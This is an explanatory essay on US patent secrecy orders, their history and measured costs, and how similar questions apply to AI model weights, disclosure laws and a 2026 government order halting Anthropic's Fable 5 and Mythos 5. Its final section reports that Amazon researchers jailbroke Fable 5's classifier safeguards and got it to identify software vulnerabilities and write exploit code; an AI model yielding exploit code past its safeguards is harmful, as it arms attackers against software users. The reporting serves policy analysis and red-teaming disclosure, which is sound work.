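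Congress first let the Patent Office withhold patents on security grounds in 1917, but only in wartime, and revived the power in 1940. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022). It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force, extended the power to peacetime.

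### From screening to secrecy

Patent Office staff with security clearances check every new application against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. The current lists are classified. The most recent one that outsiders can read dates from 1971. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that it included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. The government released a 2009 version with nearly everything below the main headings blacked out. An inventor therefore has little way of knowing in advance whether an application will be flagged.

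If an application looks sensitive, the Patent Office shows it to the agencies concerned. Under the chapter of the U.S. Code headed *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the agency's head decides whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security." If so, the Commissioner of Patents must order the invention kept secret. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency's head need only conclude that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

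Few applications receive secrecy orders. In the 1979 fiscal year, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to the agencies, which led to 243 orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 already had classification markings when they arrived because they came from the government or its contractors. The other 43 applicants may not have known that they were describing anything sensitive.

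A secrecy order binds the applicant and anyone else who knows of it. The Patent Office doesn't publish the application at 18 months. It continues to examine the application, but if the examiner finds the invention patentable, the applicant receives only a notice that a patent would issue without the order. An agency can also ask the office to seal an application completely. In 1980 two applications were under seal, and even examiners with security clearances couldn't read them.

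A secrecy order still binds an inventor who withdraws the application, because the Patent Office takes the view that the order covers the subject matter of the invention.

A secrecy order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by stating that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, no renewal is necessary. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and orders continued automatically under that declaration until March 1979. When agencies then had to review the orders, they renewed about 3,300 of them, including one that covered an application from 1933.

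USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The last column of this table shows how many of each the office issued in fiscal year 2024.

| Type | What it is for | What the applicant may do | New orders, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technical data whose export the government controls | Use the data fairly widely within export law, and file in certain countries | 145 |
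| II | Classified data | Share it under the same rules as other classified material | 103 |
| III | Everything else, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department | Disclose nothing without specific permission | 108 |

A Type I secrecy order is much less strict than it sounds. An aerospace company under one can usually keep developing its product with other American companies.

### Filing abroad

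Inventors could avoid the system by applying in another country first, so anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file abroad, unless six months have passed since the American application without a secrecy order. The American application counts as a request for the licence, so most inventors don't have to request one separately. Those who need it sooner can petition for one, and the USPTO expects nearly 7,000 such petitions a year from people who haven't filed an American application. It also expects about 144 a year from people who filed abroad without a licence by mistake and want one retroactively, because they can lose their American patent without it.

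Anyone who knowingly discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation. The criminal penalty seems to work mainly as a threat, since by 1980 the government had never prosecuted anyone under it.

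### Appeals and compensation

An applicant who objects to a secrecy order first petitions the Patent Office, which passes the petition to the agency that asked for the order. If that fails, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and in each case the order had ended before the Secretary decided. The Patent Office now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to loosen one. That is very few for more than 6,000 orders, but most of the applicants are government agencies or their contractors, who have little reason to object.

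Private inventors have more to lose. David Pelton Moore had developed an explosive that used rubber as a binder, and by 1955 he had interested the United Mine Workers in financing production. He applied for a patent that July. In March 1956 he received a secrecy order, which he said ended the union's interest. The order lasted about a year, and he never learned which agency had requested it. In 1980, at age 102, he was still suing the government over its alleged use of his invention.

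The Act gives inventors a right to compensation, both for damage from the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. The right begins only once the Patent Office says the application would otherwise succeed. The agency can agree a full settlement with the inventor. If they can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

The House Committee on Government Operations called this right to compensation "more illusory than real". Since 1945, the Defense Department had requested tens of thousands of secrecy orders, but inventors had made only 29 claims to it. The department had settled eight and denied ten, ten were still pending, and one had become the subject of a private bill in Congress. Some settlements were large. In 1961, the telephone company ITT got $1 million, plus future royalties, for a radar invention. But that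 money also covered the government's use of the invention after the secrecy order ended, so it doesn't show what the secrecy itself was worth.

The main difficulty for an inventor seeking compensation is proving what the invention would have earned when he was forbidden to show it to customers. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and lost licensing deals could count as damage, but the inventor recovered nothing because his evidence was too speculative. Defence agencies have also argued that an inventor loses nothing if the government was the only possible customer and didn't want the invention.

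### More than 6,500 orders

The number of secrecy orders in force has risen every year since 2020. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the Patent Office's figures for 2020 to 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists published those for 2018. All years are fiscal years ending on 30 September.

| Year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
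| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

For 2025, the total and the number of private inventors come from *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026). The other two figures come from an anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*. The page would be a weak source by itself, but the numbers add up: 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543.

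The number of new secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356, and it isn't clear why. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of them, and none was imposed on a private inventor.

The total keeps growing because agencies seldom lift an order. From 2020 to 2024 they lifted an average of 16 a year out of about 6,100, and at that rate clearing the existing orders would take almost four centuries. Inertia probably explains some of the delay. In 1963 the Patent Office issued an order on magnetic tiles that absorbed radar, which the Air Force used on its F-111 aircraft. The tiles were also classified, because a laboratory could have learned too much by analysing one. By 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, and destroying it would have cost about $650,000. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the technology had advanced, but the order on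 the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

### The chain reaction

The most famous secret patent was kept secret at its inventor's request. In 1934 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, applied for a British patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits an atom releases more neutrons that hit other atoms. He realised that a large enough mass of the right material would explode. The British Army saw no reason to keep the patent secret, so in 1936 he assigned it to the Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949.

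The secret patent gave only limited protection. Szilard didn't yet know which element would work. The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made his idea practical, and physicists in several countries then saw the possibility for themselves. In 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad to hold back their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway.

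The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. It also cancelled existing patents of this kind and provided compensation for their owners. The Act goes further than a secrecy order, which postpones a patent, perhaps for decades, but doesn't rule it out.

For other atomic inventions, such as reactors, Congress allowed patents but didn't want one company to control the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy and licensing it was of primary importance to the Act's aims. Other companies could then apply for a licence, and the owner received a reasonable royalty. This power covers only patents whose applications were filed before September 1979, so it has practically lapsed, except perhaps for old applications still under secrecy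 orders.

Inventors with no right to a patent could apply to a Patent Compensation Board for an award. By 1980 the board had considered 40 applications, only two of which involved secrecy orders. It rejected one, and the government settled the other for $120,000, taking all rights to the invention.

Inventors cannot force the government to keep their applications secret. In 2007 a man named Farag asked for a secrecy order on his own patent application, which covered what he said was a cheap and fast way to separate the uranium used in bombs. The Defense and Energy Departments declined, perhaps because they thought his method wouldn't work, and he sued. The judge found that he had no right to bring the case because the danger from somebody reading his application was "too remote and generalized."

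### Ciphers and scramblers in 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a device for encrypting data. A foundation connected with the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida received a secrecy order requested by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, designed by Carl Nicolai and two other inventors.

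Davida would have had trouble keeping his work secret. His department's secretary may have been sending his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He still had to name the people he had sent the report to, and he worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it himself. The university's chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, and newspapers across the country picked up the story. The Patent Office lifted the order in June.

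The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later called the Davida order a well-meaning attempt "to hold the line that had clearly already been passed by". A middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. The scrambler was a harder case, and Inman said his staff had disagreed about whether it was a threat. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted his order in October 1978, and he and his colleagues got their patent in February 1980. Inman remarked, a little sourly, that the affair had been excellent publicity for the scrambler.

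Publicity seems to have worked much better than the formal appeal in these cases, though it is hard to be sure from only two. The cases also raised the question of whether the orders were constitutional. A secrecy order is a prior restraint, meaning that the government forbids speech before it happens, and American courts are extremely reluctant to allow this. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor argues that if the government couldn't suppress its own classified documents, it should find it harder to suppress a private citizen's idea.

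The usual defence is that applicants bring the order on themselves by asking for a patent. Inman's agency made a version of this point when it said that Davida could have published in a journal without any question of an order. But the order continues after the applicant gives up on the patent, so it is more than a condition attached to a benefit. A better defence is that some disclosures are dangerous enough to justify forbidding them. Courts have long accepted that a government at war can forbid publishing the sailing dates of its troopships, and instructions for a practical nuclear weapon would presumably qualify too. Nestor thinks the Act as a whole may well be constitutional for this reason, even if particular orders are not.

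No court has settled the matter, largely because bringing a case is so difficult. The government can argue that a trial would reveal state secrets while a secrecy order is in force, and that there is nothing left to decide once the order ends. The inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles faced the second argument in *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015). They had obeyed the order until the government lifted it, and the court then held that the restriction on their speech was in the past.

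### The British version

Britain has a similar system, under section 22 of its Patents Act 1977, and is more open about it. Its patent office has published a lightly redacted 2008 list of the technologies it screens for, which makes the American secrecy about the 2009 list look excessive. The argument for secrecy is that an adversary could combine many harmless details into something useful. But the two countries cooperate closely enough that an applicant with a Type I order can file in Britain, and their lists are probably much alike.

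The British law also covers publication that would endanger public safety, whereas the American Act refers only to national security. A method for making a poison at home, if it has no military value, fits the British wording better.

### What nobody files

The Patent Office can screen only what people send it. The House committee observed that an inventor outside the defence world has to choose between publishing without protection and applying for a patent at the risk of a secrecy order. An inventor can also keep the invention as a trade secret and tell the government nothing. Inventors Digest's *top secret patents* notes that not applying is the only way to avoid the risk of an order. At a meeting in August 1945, some officials worried that secrecy orders in peacetime would lead inventors to hide their work.

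Nestor is more concerned about inventors who publish first. American law lets them apply up to a year after disclosing an invention, by which time a secrecy order would be pointless. She argues that the America Invents Act made this worse by extending the grace period to inventions used or sold abroad. That change seems less important than she suggests, because under the old law use or sale abroad didn't count against the inventor. Inventors who want patents in Europe also have good reason not to publish early, since most European countries offer little or no grace period.

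For AI, the larger gap is trade secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic apply for few patents, and an application describes a method without including the model's weights. A developer could train a model capable of helping to design a weapon, keep the weights and training recipe to itself, sell access to the model, and never send the Patent Office anything to screen. The developer would have its own reasons to guard the weights, which would give the government some of the secrecy it wants. But patent law would not let the government find out that the model existed, check how well the developer protected it, or use a secrecy order to stop the developer from posting the weights online. Export controls might apply, but they are a separate body of law.

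Weights also differ from most of what the Act was written to control because, like the radar-absorbing tiles, they are dangerous in themselves, whether or not anybody has described how to make them. The Air Force could protect the tiles because it was the customer and could classify them under its own contract. It would have no such contract for a model that a company had trained with private money.

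Congress wrote secrecy rules for atomic energy that apply even if an inventor never seeks a patent. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material must send the government a full description within 180 days of realising that it is useful, unless they have applied for a patent by then. The Atomic Energy Act also treats information about atomic weapons and nuclear material as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has no connection with the government.

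A duty to report is easier to apply to nuclear inventions than to AI models. Few people can get enriched uranium, and those who work with it generally know that they are doing so. An AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it, and users sometimes find abilities that the developer missed. A rule that required a report within 180 days of discovering a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to search thoroughly for such abilities.

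## Did secrecy orders keep secrets, and what did they cost?

Most secrecy orders are hard to study because the inventions stay hidden for years and then come out one at a time. The roughly 11,200 orders of the Second World War are an exception, because nearly all ended together. In August 1945 the Commissioner of Patents announced that he would lift them on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained in force, mostly on nuclear inventions.

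Gross used this sudden release to test whether the orders had worked and to estimate the harm they had done. He found the serial numbers of 8,475 secret applications in the archives of three wartime agencies, and 6,353 of those applications had become patents by 1979. He also found about 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government kept them secret long after the war.

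Secrecy orders were most common in a few fields. Between 1939 and 1945, the government ordered secrecy for 45% of the patents filed in cryptography, 38% in radar, and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. In each field's peak year, the share was above 60%.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. The secret patents eventually received about one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year, presumably despite the secrecy. Gross therefore relied mainly on differences in how much secrecy each firm or patent had experienced.

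### Firms that left the field

For each firm and field, Gross calculated the share of the firm's wartime applications that the government had made secret. He checked whether the firm filed any successful patent applications in that field in each five-year period before and after the war. The main sample includes only firms that had patented in the field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order there.

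The table compares a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret with a firm that had almost none made secret. It shows how many percentage points less likely the first firm was to patent in that field after the war, allowing for any difference between the two in the early 1930s.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
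| With government research contracts | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

For most firms, the government made only some applications secret. Suppose two firms each filed ten applications on radio antennas, and the government ordered secrecy for eight of the first firm's applications but only two of the second's. The estimate for all firms implies that the first firm would have been about 18 percentage points less likely than the second to patent in that field in the early 1950s.

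The losses fell on small firms and on those without a government contract. None of the estimates for contractors or larger firms is statistically distinguishable from zero. A contractor could still sell its invention to the government, and could ask for permission to discuss it with other military suppliers. A firm with no such customer could neither patent its invention nor show it to anyone. Firms with foreign business also risked losing patent rights abroad. The National Cash Register company, for example, risked losing its British patent rights because its American secrecy order forbade it to pursue an application in Britain.

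The figures for small firms are less certain than they look. They come from only 181 combinations of firm and field, and the equivalent estimate for the late 1930s, before there were any orders, was already −27. That could easily be chance, but it leaves some doubt that the two kinds of small firm were following the same trend before the war.

Firms that stopped patenting in a field may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks many of them cut back on research instead, because earlier work suggests that a switch to trade secrecy would have shown up most among large firms. This evidence is indirect, and he leaves the question open. If the firms did switch to trade secrets, the orders reduced disclosure long after the government lifted them.

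The effect lasted until 1960, even though nearly all the orders had ended in 1945. Gross suggests that firms had already moved their staff and equipment to other work and found it expensive to move back. Secrecy orders also continued in peacetime, so a firm that returned to a sensitive field could expect more of them.

### Missing products and missing follow-ons

DuPont was the largest American chemical manufacturer and received more secrecy orders than any other chemical company. Gross searched five editions of its product catalogue, published between 1938 and 1956, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed were in the catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

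The orders therefore seem to have delayed sales by a few years without preventing them. Gross notes that the public may have lost less than the inventors did, since other companies may have sold different products that did the same job.

To see whether secrecy held back later inventors, Gross compared secret patents filed early in the war with those filed late, since an applicant in 1940 might have waited five years for the release and one in 1945 waited less than a year. For each filing year, he compared the secret patents with similar ones that officials had reviewed and let through, and checked whether any later patent had cited each one by 1979.

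Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive a citation than the comparison patents. Secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to receive one, as might be expected of important inventions:

effect of longer secrecy = −6.5 − 6.4 = −12.9 percentage points

About 86% of all patents in this group received at least one citation, so the difference is roughly 15%. Contractors' patents showed no such pattern, perhaps because contractors could share their secret inventions with one another.

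The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. Later inventors cited the secret patents about as often as the comparison patents, so the orders appear to have prevented follow-on inventions in those early years without causing later inventors to overlook the originals. Longer secrecy reduced a patent's chance of receiving one or two citations but had no detectable effect on its chance of receiving many, so the most influential inventions may have recovered fully.

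Gross found little sign that officials became more selective as the war went on. If they had, the later secret patents would have been better ones, and this comparison would fail. The share of reviewed applications that officials made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, which suggests that they became less selective, although patent examiners may have been sending them stronger candidates.

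A more serious limit is that the Patent Office began printing citations on patents only in February 1947, so Gross can't see what inventors were building on while the orders were in force. Examiners also supplied most of the citations in this period, which makes the citations weak evidence of what inventors had read.

### Did the secrets stay out of print?

Gross also tested whether the orders had kept inventions secret. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. He then tracked how often they appeared each year from 1935 to 1955 in the full text of patents that had not been secret and in Google's scanned books.

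Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than words from other new patents. Then their use jumped and stayed high. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no similar jump. This is what one would expect if the orders had kept the new technology out of print until the government lifted them.

The test is weaker for some words than others. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. Fission and penicillin were new to patent titles, but the ideas were not secret. Physicists had published openly on fission in 1939, and Alexander Fleming had named penicillin in 1929. People also had good reasons, unrelated to patent law, to write more about atomic energy and antibiotics after 1945. The comparison with reviewed patents doesn't fully correct for this, because officials had imposed secrecy on the technologies most likely to become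 famous.

The secrecy orders were also only one of several wartime controls on information. An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), credited them with keeping sensitive technology out of view "as part of the security policies in place during the war". Military classification might have kept much of that technology out of print anyway. Foreign governments can also learn secrets from spies, even when nothing is published.

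### Peacetime orders, measured one step back

The wartime results might not apply in peacetime, when there is less military research and the government issues far fewer orders. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied later orders in *Do patents enable disclosure?*. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders, and excluded 421 with foreign owners from their sample.

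To examine what happened while an order was in force, the study counted citations to the earlier, public patents that each secret invention had built on, because nobody could see the secret patents to cite them.

Suppose a 1980 patent describes an antenna, and someone applies for a patent on an improved version in 1985. If the Patent Office publishes the improvement, other inventors may develop it further, and their patents will often cite the 1980 patent too. If the improvement is kept secret, some of those inventions may never appear, and the 1980 patent will receive fewer citations.

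The method probably understates the loss. Once the improvement is public, some inventors will cite it instead of the original, which lowers the citation count for the published group.

To find a fair comparison, de Rassenfosse and colleagues first matched each secret patent with published patents from the same year and technical class, using only those handled by examiners who had also dealt with a secret one. They then matched earlier patents cited by the secret patents with earlier patents cited by the published ones. Matches had to have the same class, filing year, type of owner (American or foreign) and number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order. This left 1,313 earlier patents cited by secret ones and 3,176 controls.

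The main estimate covers only secrecy orders that lasted at least three years, which leaves 505 of the 1,313, with 1,244 controls. At the time, the Patent Office published patents only when it granted them, typically after about 23 months, so a short order often hid nothing that would otherwise have been public.

| Average citations to the earlier patents | Built on by a secret invention | Controls |
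|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| While the order was in force | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| In the five years after publication | 1.34 | 2.51 |

After adjusting for other differences between the patents, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that secrecy cost each earlier patent 1.354 citations while the order was in force. They divide this by the average for the whole sample:

1.354 / 3.313 ≈ 41%

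That average includes the patents that had lost citations. The fall is about 36% when measured against the controls alone, and a statistical model designed for counts gives 29%. "Roughly 40%" is therefore towards the upper end of a plausible range, although choosing the controls more strictly gave 50%.

Citations did not catch up after the government lifted the orders. In the following five years, the earlier patents received about half as many new citations as the controls. From the start of the order to five years after publication, the estimated loss in citations is 45%. Perhaps inventors who might have worked on the idea had moved on, much as the firms in Gross's study had.

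### Is it the secrecy, or the defence industry?

The agencies may have chosen inventions in fields with little civilian future. If so, citations would have fallen even without secrecy. To check this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at orders that lasted less than a year. Secrecy should have made no difference in these cases because the patents would not have been public by then anyway. The researchers found no significant effect.

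This check is weak for the period of the order, because so few citations arrived in such a short time that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half. The result up to five years after publication is more informative, since it rules out a fall of anything close to 45%. But agencies presumably lift orders soonest on the inventions that turn out to have the least military use, so the short orders may have covered a different kind of invention.

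Missing patents from defence companies do not seem to explain the fall in citations. These companies know which technologies attract secrecy orders, and may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Some of their follow-on inventions may also have received secrecy orders and disappeared from the data. But citations fell more among companies outside the defence industry, where these problems should have had little effect. Citations from firms that did research for the Defense Department fell by about 27% of their average, and those from everyone else by about 72%.

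Citations also fell by 38% in technical classes where no patent in the data had received a secrecy order, so inventors had little reason to fear one. The decline in the sensitive classes was 42%. These checks make it likely that much of the decline was a real loss of inventions, but they can't prove it, because nobody can count inventions that their owners never tried to patent.

Citations can also mislead, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues repeated the analysis by counting later patents with similar wording. The number of such patents fell by about a quarter during the order, or by about half under a stricter definition of similarity.

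It is harder to tell which part of the secrecy did the damage, because an order stops the inventor from publishing papers, exhibiting at trade fairs and selling the product, as well as from obtaining a patent. The study found clear losses only among inventors more than 500 kilometres from the earlier patent's owner. De Rassenfosse and colleagues take this as a sign that the patent document matters, since people nearby can pick up ideas in other ways. That is plausible, but distant inventors also depend on journals and products, and the estimates for nearby inventors are too imprecise to rule out losses. The results therefore don't isolate the value of patent documents, which the studies of earlier publication and patent libraries come closer to measuring.

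### The harm nobody measured

Neither study estimates how much harm the secrecy orders prevented. A simple test for whether an order is worthwhile would be:

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of secrecy

Suppose a secrecy order costs society $10 million in lost inventions and delayed products. If an enemy could use the invention to do $1 billion of damage, the order is worth it if it makes the damage at least one percentage point less likely. If the damage would be only $20 million, the order has to make it at least 50 points less likely. The two studies provide some evidence about the cost, though they measure it in citations rather than dollars. They provide almost no evidence about how much damage an enemy could do or how much an order reduces the likelihood of it.

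A secrecy order does little to reduce the chance of harm if the enemy would have made the same discovery anyway, as several groups of physicists did with fission. Wartime officials understood this and could lift an order if they learned that the enemy had similar technology. But any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, and all four had to agree to release it. In 1945 an official complained of a "natural tendency" to play it safe by leaving orders in place. Officials had reason to be cautious, because they could be blamed for releasing something dangerous, but nobody would notice if secrecy prevented a later invention.

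Averages also hide the differences between orders. If one order in twenty prevented something terrible and the other nineteen prevented nothing, the programme as a whole could still have been well worth having. To improve it, a government would need to know which orders prevented harm, and that information isn't in the published evidence.

A government can lift a secrecy order later but can't undo a publication or a release of model weights, which is a reasonable argument for leaning towards secrecy when the danger is unknown. But both studies suggest that delay does more harm than this argument allows, because some inventors who would have built on the secret work did not return to it when it was released.

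The loss would probably differ in size for AI. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to secrecy that a company chooses. An inventor under a strict secrecy order can't sell the invention to the public, whereas an AI developer with secret weights can still sell access to a hosted model. Its customers can build products on the model, but they can't study or modify the model itself. A government therefore can't use the 41% figure to estimate how much more invention it would get by making developers release their weights.

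## What must AI developers disclose today, and when can a government stop a release?

Patent law requires disclosure from inventors who ask for a patent, while AI disclosure laws apply to developers who train a large enough model and offer it to the public. Most of those developers get no new right in return for disclosing.

### Who gets told what

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

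Under Article 53, regulators can ask for technical documentation covering the model's architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, the origin of the data and the computing power used. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter account of what it can and can't do. The public gets a summary of the training content, including the names of the large public datasets the developer used and the main web domains it scraped.

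The technical documentation is the closest thing in current law to a specification for a trained model. But it doesn't have to be detailed enough for anyone to repeat the training, and the officials who receive it must keep trade secrets confidential, so rivals don't see it.

The EU AI Act does contain one small trade of less paperwork for more openness. A developer can skip the documents for regulators and product makers if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It still has to publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

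Frontier developers can't get even that exemption, because it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The hypothetical frontier model described earlier took 1.2 × 10²⁶, twelve times the threshold. Its developer would have to write all the documents even if it released the weights. It would also have to test the model for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

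California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about safety. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

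New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Law | Who receives the information | What the developer gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulators, companies building on the model, and the public | Lawful access to the EU market, and less paperwork for smaller open-source models |
| SB 53 (California) | The public, and a state office for incidents | No new right |
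| RAISE Act (New York) | The public, and the state for incidents | No new right |

A rival could read everything a developer publishes under the two American laws and still have little idea how to train the model. That is a reasonable choice for safety laws, but it means the disclosures provide almost none of the technical instruction that a patent specification is supposed to provide.

### What developers publish in practice

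The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, rated 13 companies on what they disclosed about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop is partly due to changes in the index, which revised some of its questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a company can evidently disclose a lot if it wants to.

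*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's questions, all about the main stage of training, to 41 publicly downloadable releases from 17 model families. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and then both researchers checked every answer. The second researcher could see the existing answers while checking.

For 27 of the 41 releases, the developer had published the weights but little else. For the other 14, it had also published training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it.

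| Releases | Average score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights only | 5.2 | 1–10 |
| Weights, code and data | 16.1 | 14–18 |

Publishing code and data earns points, which explains part of the gap between the groups. The low scores for open-weight models are more informative. Most of these developers stated how much data they had used, but only five of the 27 met the standard for explaining how they acquired it, and none had released the training code. In patent terms, nearly all of them had deposited a sample without explaining how to make it.

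Developers also tend to disclose less as a model family develops. Islam and Zaman looked at ten families and compared each release with the one before it. Disclosure scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six, and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

The total for Meta's Llama models fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but it doesn't reflect a change in what Meta disclosed. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and the share that came from each. For Llama 3.1, it explained in some detail how it had cleaned the data but did not give an equivalent list of sources.

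The scoring is strict enough that several developers who reported the chip-hours they had used got no credit for computing power, because they didn't explain how they had arrived at the figure. A developer with a low score may therefore still have disclosed some useful information. The search for reports ended on 29 August 2026, less than a month after the Commission gained its power to impose fines, so the audit can't show whether enforcement will reverse the trend.

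### A letter on a Friday evening

Governments can also stop a developer from offering a model. The United States did this in June 2026 using a law that Congress wrote for exports.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were hosted and ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

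Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, in any country, "until further notice". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter.

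Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Security Agency was among the users who lost access, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports.

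### Was the danger real?

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He didn't say in the letter what the evidence was. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

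Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the findings and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do both. Moonshot releases models with open weights, so if Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep these abilities from foreign intelligence services.

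Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Anthropic also reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

The government still had a serious argument. By Anthropic's account, only the most skilled human experts could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the model on sale to the public differed from it only in its safeguards. An official who had just heard about a narrow jailbreak on a Friday could not easily tell whether it was the first sign of a much broader one, and waiting over the weekend might have caused harm. The administration also said that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights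 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

That might justify a pause of a few days, but it is harder to see why Fable 5 needed to stay off for eighteen days, or why the order covered a Canadian hospital as well as a Russian spy agency.

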